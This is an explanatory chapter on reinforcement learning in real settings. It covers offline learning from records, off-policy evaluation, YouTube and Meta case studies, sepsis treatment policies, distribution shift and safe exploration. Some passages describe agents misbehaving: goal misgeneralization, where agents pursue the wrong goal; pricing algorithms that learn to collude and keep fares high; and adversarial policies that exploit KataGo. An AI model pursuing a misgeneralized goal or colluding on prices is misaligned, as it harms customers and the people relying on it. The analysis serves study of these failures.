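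## Learning and testing from records of past decisions

Both simulators and learned models need real data, which can't be collected by trial and error in some settings. An advertising company could lose millions of dollars within hours if an undertrained policy set its bids, and a hospital can't test random doses on patients. *Offline reinforcement learning* avoids new trials by learning a policy from a fixed record of past decisions.

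A record shows only what happened after the action taken. An ordinary learner values each situation by its best available action, so it also has to guess the values of actions that nobody took. Like a planner with a faulty model, it favours actions whose values it overestimates, and it passes the inflated values back to earlier situations. A learner that could act would try such an action, get a poor reward and correct its estimate, but an offline learner, which has only the records, can't. Offline algorithms therefore usually lower their estimates for unfamiliar actions or stay close to the old policy. In one of Rawat's pricing simulations, algorithms with such a correction did better than the policy that produced the records, and algorithms without one did worse.

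### What the records have to contain

*Coverage* is the extent to which the recorded data include the situations a new policy would reach and the actions it would take. If a bus depot has always replaced engines at 200,000 miles, its records contain no evidence about running them to 250,000.

Analysts also need to know how likely the old policy was to choose each action, so that they can correct for actions it favoured. A program can save these probabilities as it acts, but if a mechanic decided by experience, analysts have to estimate them from the mechanic's choices.

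Those estimates can be misleading if something missing from the records influenced both the decision and the outcome, a problem called *hidden confounding*. For example, mechanics might tend to overhaul engines that make a knocking noise but not record the noise.

| Engines | Failures after an overhaul | Failures without an overhaul |
|---|---|---|
| Knocking | 40 of 80 | 14 of 20 |
| Quiet | 2 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
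| All | 42 of 100 | 30 of 100 |

An overhaul reduces the failure rate from 70% to 50% in one group and from 20% to 10% in the other. But the depot's records contain only the bottom row, which makes overhauls look harmful. A policy trained on these records would stop overhauling engines, and the overall failure rate would rise to 45%. Overhauling every engine would have lowered it to 30%. If a program had randomly chosen which engines to overhaul, the noise could not have influenced the choice, and the comparison would have been fair.

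### Reweighting past records

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would do from data that another policy produced. One common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records that resemble what the new policy would have done. If the old policy chose action a in situation s with probability β(a | s), and the new policy would choose it with probability π(a | s), the weight of a record is

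w = product over all steps of π(a | s) / β(a | s)

The new policy's estimated return is the average of w × return over all the records.

Suppose a depot tossed a coin each month for ten months to decide whether to service each bus, and its managers now want to evaluate a fixed schedule. Each toss had an even chance of matching the schedule, so a bus's full record matches with a probability of 1 in 1,024. The ratio at each matching step is 1 / 0.5 = 2, so a matching record gets a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Every other record gets a weight of zero, even if it matches in nine of the ten months.

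This method is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off. With 2,048 buses, the managers can expect about two matches. If three buses match and each earned the maximum return of 100, the estimate is 3 × 1,024 × 100 / 2,048 = 150, which is above the maximum. About one time in seven, no bus matches and the estimate is zero. Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records would reduce the 150 to 100. This variant, *weighted importance sampling*, introduces some bias, and the estimate still depends on only three buses.

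A policy close to the old one is much easier to evaluate. If the new policy chose one action with 60% probability each month instead of 50%, the weights would range from about 0.1 to 6.2, and every record would contribute.

Analysts can also fit a model or value function to the records and use it to predict the new policy's return. These predictions are steadier, but they may be wrong where the records have poor coverage. *Doubly robust* methods start from such a prediction and correct it with the weighted records.

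### A market where random discounts were not enough

Rawat tested these methods in a simulated market where the true value of each policy was known. A shop offers each of 40 customers in turn one of six discounts, from 0% to 25%. Customers come to expect the average discount offered so far, and are less likely to buy if they get a smaller one. Frequent discounts therefore reduce later sales. None of the six candidate policies planned ahead, and the best one was to charge full price.

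Rawat produced three sets of 500 records, fitted a value function to each set, and used it to rank the candidates. The table gives averages over ten repetitions. The candidates' true values ranged from 3.61 to 3.95, so picking the wrong one could lose at most 0.34.

| Source of the records | Share of the best policy's situations below almost all those recorded | Correlation between estimated and true ranking | Loss from picking the top-ranked policy |
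|---|---|---|---|
| Random discounts | 75% | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| A short-sighted policy with some random choices | 90% | −0.33 | 0.25 |
| Seven different past policies | 0% | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The random records included every discount many times, but they were almost useless for ranking the policies because they rarely included the situations that some policies would create. Random discounts average out near the middle of the range, so customers soon expect a moderate discount. Customers of a shop that always charges full price expect no discount. The records included plenty of full-price offers, but mostly to customers who were used to discounts.

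The value function undervalued the best policy and overvalued the short-sighted one. Importance sampling did no better. The weights for the best policy were so uneven that the 500 random records were equivalent to only about 1.5 equally weighted ones.

Records from varied past policies worked much better because each policy had led customers to expect something different. The comparison favours these records somewhat, since one of the seven past policies was already similar to the best policy, charging full price apart from occasional random choices. A company that had never tried anything similar would have records with worse coverage.

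### YouTube's recommendations

YouTube has huge records of past recommendations, but its engineers considered it impractical to simulate viewers realistically. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2018), Chen, Beutel and colleagues trained a policy on these records to nominate videos from a catalogue of millions. Several other programs also nominated videos, and a separate model ranked all the nominations before viewers saw them. The policy did not use planning in training or in use.

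A learner that ignores how its records were produced tends to favour whatever the old policy showed most. In one demonstration, ten items were worth 1 to 10 points, and the old policy showed the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, the new policy chose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy had shown it. It gave the best item a probability of only 4.5%, while the items worth 5 and 6 points got 13.6% each. When each record's weight was divided by the old policy's probability of showing that item, the new policy learned to choose the best item.

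YouTube could not record those probabilities, because many of the nominating programs were outside the team's control and some always made the same choice in the same situation. The team trained part of the neural network to estimate them instead. It also left out the ratios for later recommendations and capped the ratio for the current one at about 20. These shortcuts add bias but stop a few records from dominating the training. When the team raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) describes a later recommender that multiplies the ratios over several steps.

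Chen and colleagues' main innovation was to allow for the fact that YouTube shows many videos at once. If the policy draws K videos and gives one of them a probability of π, they multiply the update for that video by

K · (1 − π)^(K − 1)

With K = 16, the multiplier is about 13.8 for a video with a probability of 1%, so training quickly promotes a good but neglected video. For a video with a probability of 20%, the multiplier is 0.56. That video already has a 97% chance of being among the nominations, and promoting it further would leave less room for others.

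In live tests, the basic correction nearly tripled the share of nominations from outside the most-nominated videos, but it did not significantly change watch time. Adding the multiplier then raised watch time by 0.85%. Training on data from a policy that made some random choices and served 5% of users raised watch time by 0.07% compared with training on the same amount of less varied data. None of these tests isolated the benefit of considering later rewards, as Rawat points out, so the gains may come entirely from correcting the records.

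### Meta's bidding

Meta places bids on behalf of advertisers who want the most value from a fixed budget. Its existing controller set a new bid for each campaign every minute, using a formula with about two dozen adjustable numbers. Korenkevych, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Production Bidding Policies*, used offline learning to adjust those numbers.

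The old formula always gave the same bid in the same situation, so its records contained little information about other bids. For two weeks, the team added random noise to the bids on a small share of traffic, typically changing them by about 5% and never by more than 50%. This lowered performance on that traffic by about 0.5%, which was close to the most the company would accept. The resulting records covered about 200,000 campaigns, and the team knew exactly how each bid was generated.

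The team used conservative Q-learning to train a neural network to estimate the long-term value of each bid. This method lowers the estimated values of bids in general and raises those of bids the old policy would make, so the new policy chooses an unfamiliar bid only if it looks much better. In Meta's simulator, too weak a penalty made training unstable, and too strong a penalty left the policy almost unchanged. An intermediate setting improved performance by more than 0.5%.

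The live gain was 0.17% (95% confidence interval 0.05% to 0.30%), and it was 0.16% in a second test after launch. Each test covered about 50 billion advert displays. Meta deployed only the adjusted formula and discarded the neural networks, so no planning took place in training or in use.

Adding the noise was probably worthwhile. If Meta had added it to 1% of traffic for two weeks, a 0.17% gain across all traffic would have made up for the losses in about ten hours. But the method can reliably find only modest improvements. Korenkevych and colleagues note that a policy trained this way can't safely move far from the one that produced the data, and their policy was also limited to what the old formula could express.

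### Learning to treat sepsis

Hospitals can't add noise so freely. Sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure, contributes to more than 270,000 deaths a year in the United States. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. They have to adjust both repeatedly, and too much fluid can damage organs. Since hospitals keep detailed records of intensive care, sepsis treatment looks like a natural use for offline learning.

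The most prominent attempt, according to *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), is the AI Clinician, which researchers introduced in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They fitted a model to patient records and used it to compute which doses to recommend. The finished policy looks up a recommendation for the patient's current condition without searching ahead. Jeter and colleagues questioned in a 2019 critique whether the system had learned optimal treatment. Its developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied with more details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019).

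Three of those developers had also worked on *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), which explains why such policies are hard to evaluate. The team trained its own sepsis policies on records of 19,275 patients. Every four hours, a policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It earned 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died.

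The policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. In the records, most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. There were no data on similar patients who went untreated, so the algorithm estimated that a rarely tried option might be better than treatments with known poor results. The main safety problem with learning from records is that a policy can look best because it chooses the actions with the least evidence against them, even though doctors may have avoided those actions for good reason.

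Evaluation on the same records may not reveal the mistake. Each patient's stay involved an average of 13 decisions. Even if doctors agreed with a policy half the time, only about one patient in 8,000 would have received the recommended treatment throughout, or two or three patients in the whole dataset. Standard importance sampling gave estimates far outside the possible range of −100 to 100.

Estimates from a fitted model were steadier but far too optimistic. The doctors' policy was worth about 30 points, after discounting for the length of stay, and a policy that saved every patient would have been worth about 50. The model's estimate for the learned policy was about 70, which would require every patient to survive and leave intensive care in less than half the usual time. The learned policy appeared better than the doctors' under one doubly robust method, but this advantage disappeared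 with a method that didn't use the model.

The recommendations also depended on arbitrary choices, which would give a doctor little reason to trust them. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' conditions into 100 groups and trained a policy on them. When they repeated the sorting on the same records from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on 26% of treatments. With 200 groups, agreement fell to 14%.

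### When to start vasopressin

Doctors usually treat septic shock, a severe form of sepsis, with the vasopressor norepinephrine, and may later add a second one, vasopressin. In a more recent and narrower study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used records of 3,608 patients in California to train a policy that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. They tested it on records of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. Records that match the policy's advice are easier to find for a single yes-or-no decision than for a choice among 25 combinations of doses. The policy bases its advice on the patient's current condition and does not search ahead.

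The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It also tended to start vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine. When doctors' decisions matched the policy's, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower, after adjusting for recorded differences between patients. The policy also did better than the doctors' decisions when evaluated by weighted importance sampling.

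Among patients who received vasopressin and for whom the policy also recommended it, only 14% started in the recommended hour. The mortality comparison counted every hour in which the doctor's decision matched the policy's recommendation, including hours when the doctor waited and the policy recommended waiting. The mortality result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave each part of the reward equal weight.

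Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, question the study's reward. It subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose, so 20 reductions in the same patient could cancel out a death, ignoring discounting. They also argue that the study compared the policy with simple rules that start vasopressin later than current guidelines suggest. Beating those rules is weak evidence that a complex policy is necessary.

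Their most serious concern is that the records did not include which antibiotics patients received, whether doctors had brought the source of infection under control, or the results of bacterial cultures. Each of these could affect both treatment and survival. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that a missing factor could fully explain their result if it changed both the likelihood of following the policy and the risk of death about 1.46-fold. Receiving the right antibiotic could plausibly have effects that large. They also ran two checks for confounding, and neither found a problem, but such checks can't rule out every missing cause.

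The severity of a patient's illness can mislead in the same way. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) reports that patients who received vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses were more likely to die, and attributes this to how sick they were rather than to the exact timing. Murray and colleagues also cite pooled results from earlier randomised trials, in which drugs of this type reduced the risk of death by about 5%, with a margin of error that included no benefit. These results make the new study's 19% reduction in the odds of death less likely, but they don't refute it, because a well-timed drug could do better than the average.

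### Whether more data would help

More records of the same kind would make the estimates more precise and help with decisions that doctors rarely make. They would not help with decisions that doctors never make, and they would not remove hidden confounding. If the depot's table covered two million engines instead of 200, overhauls would still appear to raise the failure rate from 30% to 42%, and the managers would be more confident in the wrong conclusion.

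Hospitals could collect more useful data by recording more of the reasons for each treatment, such as test results and the doctor's assessment of the infection. Records from hospitals with different treatment habits could improve coverage, as varied past policies did in Rawat's market, although hospitals also differ in their patients and quality of care. Developers could also show doctors how many similar patients had received each recommended treatment, and withhold the recommendation if there were too few.

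Randomisation deals with hidden causes directly, because chance decides who gets which treatment. It is ethical when doctors don't know which of two accepted treatments is better, and the timing of vasopressin may be such a case. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a randomised trial in which hospitals start the drug at either a low or a high dose of other vasopressors. Doctors can still depart from the assigned threshold when a patient needs something else. The trial could show whether starting earlier saves lives, but not whether a learned policy would do better than either of the two fixed thresholds it compares.

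For that, researchers would have to test the policy itself on new patients. Kalimouttou and colleagues called for randomised trials of their policy before doctors use it, and HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the team plans to introduce it in clinical settings. In March 2026, Murray and colleagues still described the evidence for it as retrospective.

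## Settings that change, hide information or contain other agents

The sepsis records left out which antibiotics patients received, so a policy built on them would also fail to account for those antibiotics in use. Hidden information is one of three ways practical problems differ from a board game, and each makes a plan based on an old model fail in a different way.

- **Partial observability** means that the agent cannot see everything that matters. A bus driver can't see an accident around the corner, so a plan made from the visible road picks the same route whether the way ahead is clear or blocked.
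- **Drift** means that the rules change over time, whatever the agent does. If the council closes a bridge, a plan based on last year's journey times sends buses to a bridge they can't cross.
- **Other agents** respond to what the agent does. When a depot adds a profitable eight o'clock bus, a rival company may start running one at five to eight. The depot's forecast was right until the depot acted on it.

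A traffic report would help with the accident, and newer data would help with the bridge. Neither is enough against the rival, who can move again after the depot adjusts.

### What the agent can't see

An agent can partly make up for hidden facts by remembering what has happened. Suppose one engine in ten has a crack that the manager can't see. A cracked engine overheats in 50% of weeks and a sound one in 5%. After one week of overheating, the chance that the engine is cracked rises from 10% to 53%, and after two in a row, to 92%. A policy based only on this week's temperature would choose the same action in both cases. As *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* points out, designers can always define the state as the entire history, but the history is often far too large for this to be practical.

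The result of each auction that Meta's bidding system enters depends on every competing campaign, but Rawat explains that the system observes little beyond data about its own campaign, such as how much of the budget it has spent and its average past bid. It therefore cannot distinguish a rival's change of strategy from chance.

Hidden facts can also look like drift. Suppose a sound engine has a 1% chance of failing each month and a cracked one has a 20% chance. If the share of cracked engines grows from a tenth to a half, the fleet's failure rate rises from 2.9% to 10.5%, even though neither kind of engine has become more likely to fail. A manager who refitted the model to recent failures would predict 10.5% for every engine, which is about ten times the true rate for sound engines and half the true rate for cracked ones. The manager could solve this by inspecting engines for cracks, but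 not by collecting newer data alone.

### Losing competence and pursuing the wrong goal

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Drift causes it, and so does moving a policy to a new city. It usually makes the policy perform worse.

Zhao, Qiu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*, measured how quickly this can happen in Alibaba's advertising auctions. They trained two bidding policies on one day of records and tested them in a simulation of another day. Neither policy used planning, during training or afterwards. The first made a decision for each auction. For ten advertisers, it raised the value of purchases per unit of advertising cost by an average of 250% over Alibaba's usual method on the training day, but on the test day it did 10% worse than that method. The second chose once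 an hour how strongly to bid, based on hourly totals, which followed similar patterns from day to day. Its gain was 120% on the training day and still 99% on the test day.

A policy can also stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained model-free agents, which did not plan, on simple video games and then changed one feature of each game.

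| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, an obstacle course | The coin is always at the right-hand end | The coin can be anywhere | Generally ignored the coin and ran to the end |
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is always in the top right corner | The cheese can be anywhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze with a line | The goal is a yellow line | There is a red line and a yellow gem | Usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials) |
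| Keys and chests | Chests earn points and outnumber keys two to one | Keys outnumber chests two to one | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

In each case the agent still avoided obstacles or found its way through the maze. This failure is called *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent acts capably in a new setting but seems to optimise something other than the reward it trained on. It differs from reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the stated reward, because these agents scored badly on a reward that was correct.

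Langosco and colleagues made "acts capably" precise by comparing how probable a policy's behaviour would be if it came from an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it came from an arbitrary rule with no goal. Low reward counts as goal misgeneralization if the behaviour is more probable under the agent. In a small grid world, a policy that walked to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger settings.

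This happened because the two goals, running to the right and reaching the coin, earned exactly the same reward in every training level. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, but when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level.

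Later work has looked for more systematic remedies. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) separates levels where the wrong goal clearly lowers an agent's score from levels where it barely does. An agent that pursues keys as a goal in themselves does almost as well as one that pursues only chests when there are three keys and ten chests, but it wastes time on detours when there are ten keys and three chests. Minimax regret training minimises the largest shortfall from the best possible score, so it gives extra weight to levels where a wrong goal lowers the score a lot. *CoinRun* (2023) instead reports that an agent that kept learning in the changed levels, without any reward there, generalised correctly. Measuring the problem also takes care, because goal misgeneralization depends on how an agent's preferences and capabilities interact. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization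 in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore plots the two together. In that paper's mazes, even an agent moving at random usually reaches one of the objects before time runs out, so reaching one is weak evidence of skill.

For all these remedies, either a person must suspect which features might stop occurring together, or a training method must find them. In a video game, the designer can move the coin. But if all of a bus depot's breakdowns have happened at the terminus, its managers may not realise that their policy for sending spare buses has learned to send them to the terminus instead of to the breakdown.

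Better planning doesn't fix this failure, because an accurate model of a new setting only helps a policy reach the wrong goal sooner. The agent's value estimates can also be wrong in a different way from its policy, so a search guided by both could combine the two errors. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues made the final wall passable. The value estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had usually been, but the policy went through the wall and kept going right in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it.

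### Whether a deployed agent should keep learning

Engineers usually train a policy, freeze it, and retrain it when its performance drops. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that this only postpones the problem in what they call measurable deployment, where an agent can't realistically find the best possible policy but still receives a reliable reward signal after launch. They say such an agent should never stop learning.

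An agent can face change from four sources after launch. Its own actions can alter its environment, as when recommendations change viewers' tastes. Outside conditions can shift with the seasons or as machines age. People can revise the goal, for instance after a new regulation. The agent will also meet some situations that no finite period of training could have covered.

Behdin and colleagues' own experiment uses a simulated pendulum that an agent has to swing upright while rust builds up in the joint. The agent, which did not plan, learned throughout one run of 250,000 steps, and the team froze copies of its policy every 30,000 steps. On an ordinary pendulum, the later frozen copies did as well as the agent that kept learning, but on the rusting one they got worse because they had never learned to push hard enough. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but in a setting where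 the reward stays exact and a failed swing does no harm. The team acknowledges that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

Behdin and colleagues also give two commercial examples. Cursor Tab, which suggests code, handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers can release an updated model and collect new data from it in about two hours. It showed 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. It learns from the immediate response to each suggestion and does not plan. The ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a matching system in 2021 that updates its estimates from live results, and reported more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. The system takes later trips into account through learned values, much as DiDi's does. Behdin and colleagues don't report how either system would have done if it had stopped learning at launch, so the figures don't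 isolate the benefit of continual learning.

Behdin and colleagues answer several objections:

- **Companies already retrain their models.** They accept that regular retraining is a form of adaptation, but object that people decide when it happens, so it is limited by what those people notice.
- **Good training generalises.** They reply that it gives an agent a better start but can't cover everything that will happen over years of use.
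- **Some problems don't change.** They agree that a program that has solved checkers has nothing left to learn. But a factory robot that repeats one movement may seem equally settled, and its joints still wear.
- **The reward may be missing or wrong after launch.** They largely concede this. A failing sensor could teach the agent the wrong lesson, and their argument covers only signals that people can trust.

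The remaining objection is about safety. Engineers can test a frozen policy extensively, list its failures and decide where to allow it, and the test results stay relevant because the policy doesn't change. Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy can become unsafe as its surroundings change. They would monitor a learning agent constantly and keep a fallback ready.

Their reply shows that freezing has risks, but not that continual learning has smaller ones. Every update produces a policy that nobody has fully tested, and the people who supply the feedback gain some control over how the agent changes. The better choice probably depends on how quickly the setting changes relative to how long testing takes. If engine wear patterns shift over several years and a full test takes two weeks, a depot loses little by freezing the policy, watching its results, and testing each replacement before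 release. Waiting two weeks for each update makes less sense when programmers' habits change daily and a bad suggestion takes one keystroke to dismiss. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* describes a case where freezing worked well. An agent trained entirely in simulation, then beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo as a fixed controller, and the game's physics and rules stayed the same.

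### Learning from a few people at a time

Health apps need to adapt but have little data to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* describes apps that decide during the day whether to send someone a prompt, such as a suggestion to take a walk. The state might include heart rate and reported stress, and the app learns from how the person responds. It can do this without searching through possible futures. The survey describes the results of recent clinical trials as promising, but lists several obstacles to wider use.

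An app that prompts people to walk may make too few decisions to learn quickly what works for one person. Suppose a prompt raises the chance of a walk from 40% to 50%. By a standard calculation, an app that prompted half the time would need about 770 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At two decisions a day, that takes more than a year. The app could learn faster by pooling data from many people, but it would then learn what works on average, and some people may respond in the opposite way.

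The app also can't experiment freely, because badly timed prompts burden people, and a person who deletes the app supplies no more data. Developers can't rely on an earlier trial either, because its participants may have been different, and phones, sensors and medical practice can change within a few years. The variables may change too, for example if a new watch measures sleep but an older one did not.

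The survey proposes a cycle in which the algorithm learns during each deployment and researchers use the data to revise it before the next. This approach lies between freezing a policy and letting it learn indefinitely. It lets people fix problems the algorithm can't fix itself, such as a missing variable or an unsuitable reward, but the population may still change before the revised version is deployed.

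### The weakness in a superhuman Go program

An opponent can search for a policy's weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plans with a tree search both in training and in play. The attacker trained much as AlphaZero did, but against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. Whenever its search reached KataGo's turn, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. It had no access to the network's weights.

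Researchers first trained an attacker that tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing early and ending the game while behind on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a new attacker. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo did not react until it was too late to save the stones.

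This attacker won 97% of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, enough for KataGo to play well above human level, and 72% against KataGo running ten million. But the attacker lost to human amateurs. Human experts also learned to use its strategy without a computer's help.

KataGo's average strength is different from its worst-case strength. Suppose a program plays 1,000 opponents, always beating 999 of them and beating the last one 3% of the time. Its average win rate is 99.9%, but its worst-case win rate is 3%, and an opponent who can choose a strategy will choose the last opponent's. Testing against randomly chosen players would almost certainly miss the problem.

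More search helped, but not enough, probably because most lines of search end with the network's estimate of a position. If its estimates are wrong for rings of stones in general, extra simulations repeat the error until the search is deep enough to reach the capture.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to start a small share of its practice games from positions like those in the attack. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo through nine rounds against new attackers. For the third, they built a program around a transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. They then trained fresh attackers against each defence. The 27% figure below comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research institute FAR AI.

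| Program under attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in December 2023, with example positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023, with example positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with more examples | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
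| The transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't rank the defences. The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096. The defences also worked well against attacks that KataGo had already seen. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that a May 2023 version, playing without search, beat the original attacker in 94.1% of games. But a retrained attacker still won 47% of games against the defended KataGo from that year at 4,096 simulations. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which people found easy to recognise, but KataGo had learned to handle the examples without learning the general idea.

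The computation needed also favoured the attacker. In the nine-round training, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many attacks the team could cover. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while an attacker is still learning. Continual learning has an advantage here, because a frozen policy stays the same while an attacker practises against it.

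Other work supports this. *ResTNet* (2024) proposes another transformer-based defence for Go, on the grounds that recognising a ring requires a view of the whole board. Tseng and colleagues mention a hybrid network that was more robust but still vulnerable. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) reports that agents trained by self-play on small poker games and other tasks were brittle when an attacker could remove some of their actions, and that further training did not help them recover. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) found that card-game agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against an opponent trained to exploit them, although it tested each defence only once.

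A practical system's average performance is less informative when someone could gain from making the system fail. Nobody gains from confusing the controller of an office's heating, so its average performance over several winters is fairly informative. The average is much less informative for a fraud detector or a bidding agent, because an opponent can keep trying different tactics until one works.

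### A thousand bidders

Other agents can make a policy less effective without intending to. After their simulations, Zhao and colleagues tested the hourly policy in Alibaba's live auctions. For ten advertisers who bid on separate keywords, purchases per unit of cost rose by an average of 35.04% compared with the usual method, although individual results ranged from a 10% loss to a 65% gain. When a thousand competing advertisers used the policy, the average gain was only 6.29%.

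Suppose a policy learns that clicks are cheap at seven in the morning. One advertiser saves money by moving its budget to that hour, but if a thousand do so, the price rises and the savings disappear. A simulator that replays old records would not reproduce this price increase.

Zhao and colleagues then added a shared reward, so that each agent learned from all the advertisers' results as well as its own, and the gain rose to 13.01%. They say only that competition could have caused the earlier fall, and the ten advertisers may have differed from the thousand in other ways. The partial recovery makes their explanation more convincing, because the two policies tested on the thousand advertisers differed mainly in the reward. But that test ran for only one day, so it doesn't show whether the gain lasted. *Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (Jin,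 Song and colleagues, 2018), another Alibaba study, also found that coordinated bidding agents achieved better overall results than purely self-interested ones.

### Prices that stay high

Coordination can cut waste among bidders, but it can harm customers when the agents are sellers. Rawat cites Calvano and colleagues (2020) for *algorithmic collusion*, in which pricing algorithms that learn independently end up keeping prices above the competitive level. Unlike Alibaba's bidders, these algorithms don't need a shared reward.

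This can be profitable when, for example, two bus companies run the same route and each sets a high or a low fare every week. If both choose high, each earns 30, and if both choose low, each earns 20. If only one chooses low, it earns 45 and the other earns 5. In any single week, a company earns more with the low fare, whatever its rival does.

Now suppose one company charges the high fare until the other undercuts it, and the low fare from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the other company earns 30 / (1 − 0.9) = 300 by keeping its fare high. Undercutting earns it 45 in the first week and 20 a week after that, or 45 + 0.9 × 200 = 225. An agent that values future rewards this much therefore has reason to keep its fare high, which leaves passengers paying more. If the discount factor were below 0.6, undercutting would earn more.

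The arithmetic shows that high fares can last once both companies follow such rules, but it doesn't show that learning algorithms would find those rules in a real market. Agents that learn by trial and error may need far more rounds of pricing than they get before market conditions change. Real companies may also use different algorithms, replace them often, or face new competitors that haven't learned to keep fares high. Results from simulated markets are therefore better evidence that the risk exists than of how common it is.

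It would be hard to detect, because the programs need not exchange messages and a high fare may reflect high costs. A regulator with access to a company's pricing agent could test it in a simulator by having a rival cut its fare for one week. If the agent responded with low fares for a long period and then returned to the high one, that would suggest it had learned to punish competition.

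## Mistakes that can be bounded or undone

Engineers at a bus company can let an agent learn from its mistakes when it sets fares. If fares are too low, the company loses some money, notices the problem and raises them again. The engineers can't let an agent learn brake maintenance this way, because someone may die if it leaves failing brakes on a bus.

Harm is *bounded* if no single mistake can cause a loss greater than the operator can bear. A mistake is *reversible* if later actions can restore the earlier situation at acceptable expense. A mistake can have either property without the other. Scrapping a sound engine is irreversible, but the depot loses at most the value of that engine. A wrong fare is easy to change, but it can cost a great deal if nobody notices for a year.

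An agent that learns by trial and error has to try actions whose results it can't predict well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes *safe exploration* as ensuring that these trials don't have harmful or irrecoverable consequences that outweigh their long-term value. For example, a cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

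### How small risks add up

If each decision has a probability p of causing an irreversible loss, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one loss in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A cooling controller that acts every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. If each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of wrecking a machine, the chance of wrecking at least one is 10% in a year and 65% in ten years. For the yearly risk to be one in a thousand, the risk per decision has to be about one in 105 million.

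Frequent cheap mistakes and rare costly ones can produce the same average loss. Both controllers below lose an average of 10 pence per decision.

| | Frequent, cheap mistakes | Rare, costly mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per decision | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| Loss per mistake | £1 | £1 million |
| Average loss per year | £10,512 | £10,512 |
| Average time between mistakes | 50 minutes | 95 years |

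Maximising average reward gives no reason to prefer either controller. An agent can learn to avoid the minor mistake because it encounters about 29 examples a day. It would probably run for decades before encountering the serious one, so it has to learn about that danger from people, a simulator or records of past accidents.

### Limits on average cost

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost to the usual decision problem. The agent tries to

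maximise the average of Σ γᵗ · rₜ, while keeping the average of Σ γᵗ · cₜ at or below d

Here c is the cost at each step, d is the cost budget, and r and γ are the reward and discount factor as before.

The limit applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out a disaster. Suppose a depot allows an average of £1,000 of fire damage a year. A policy that causes exactly £1,000 of minor damage every year meets the limit, but so does one that usually causes none and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of burning down the £1 million depot.

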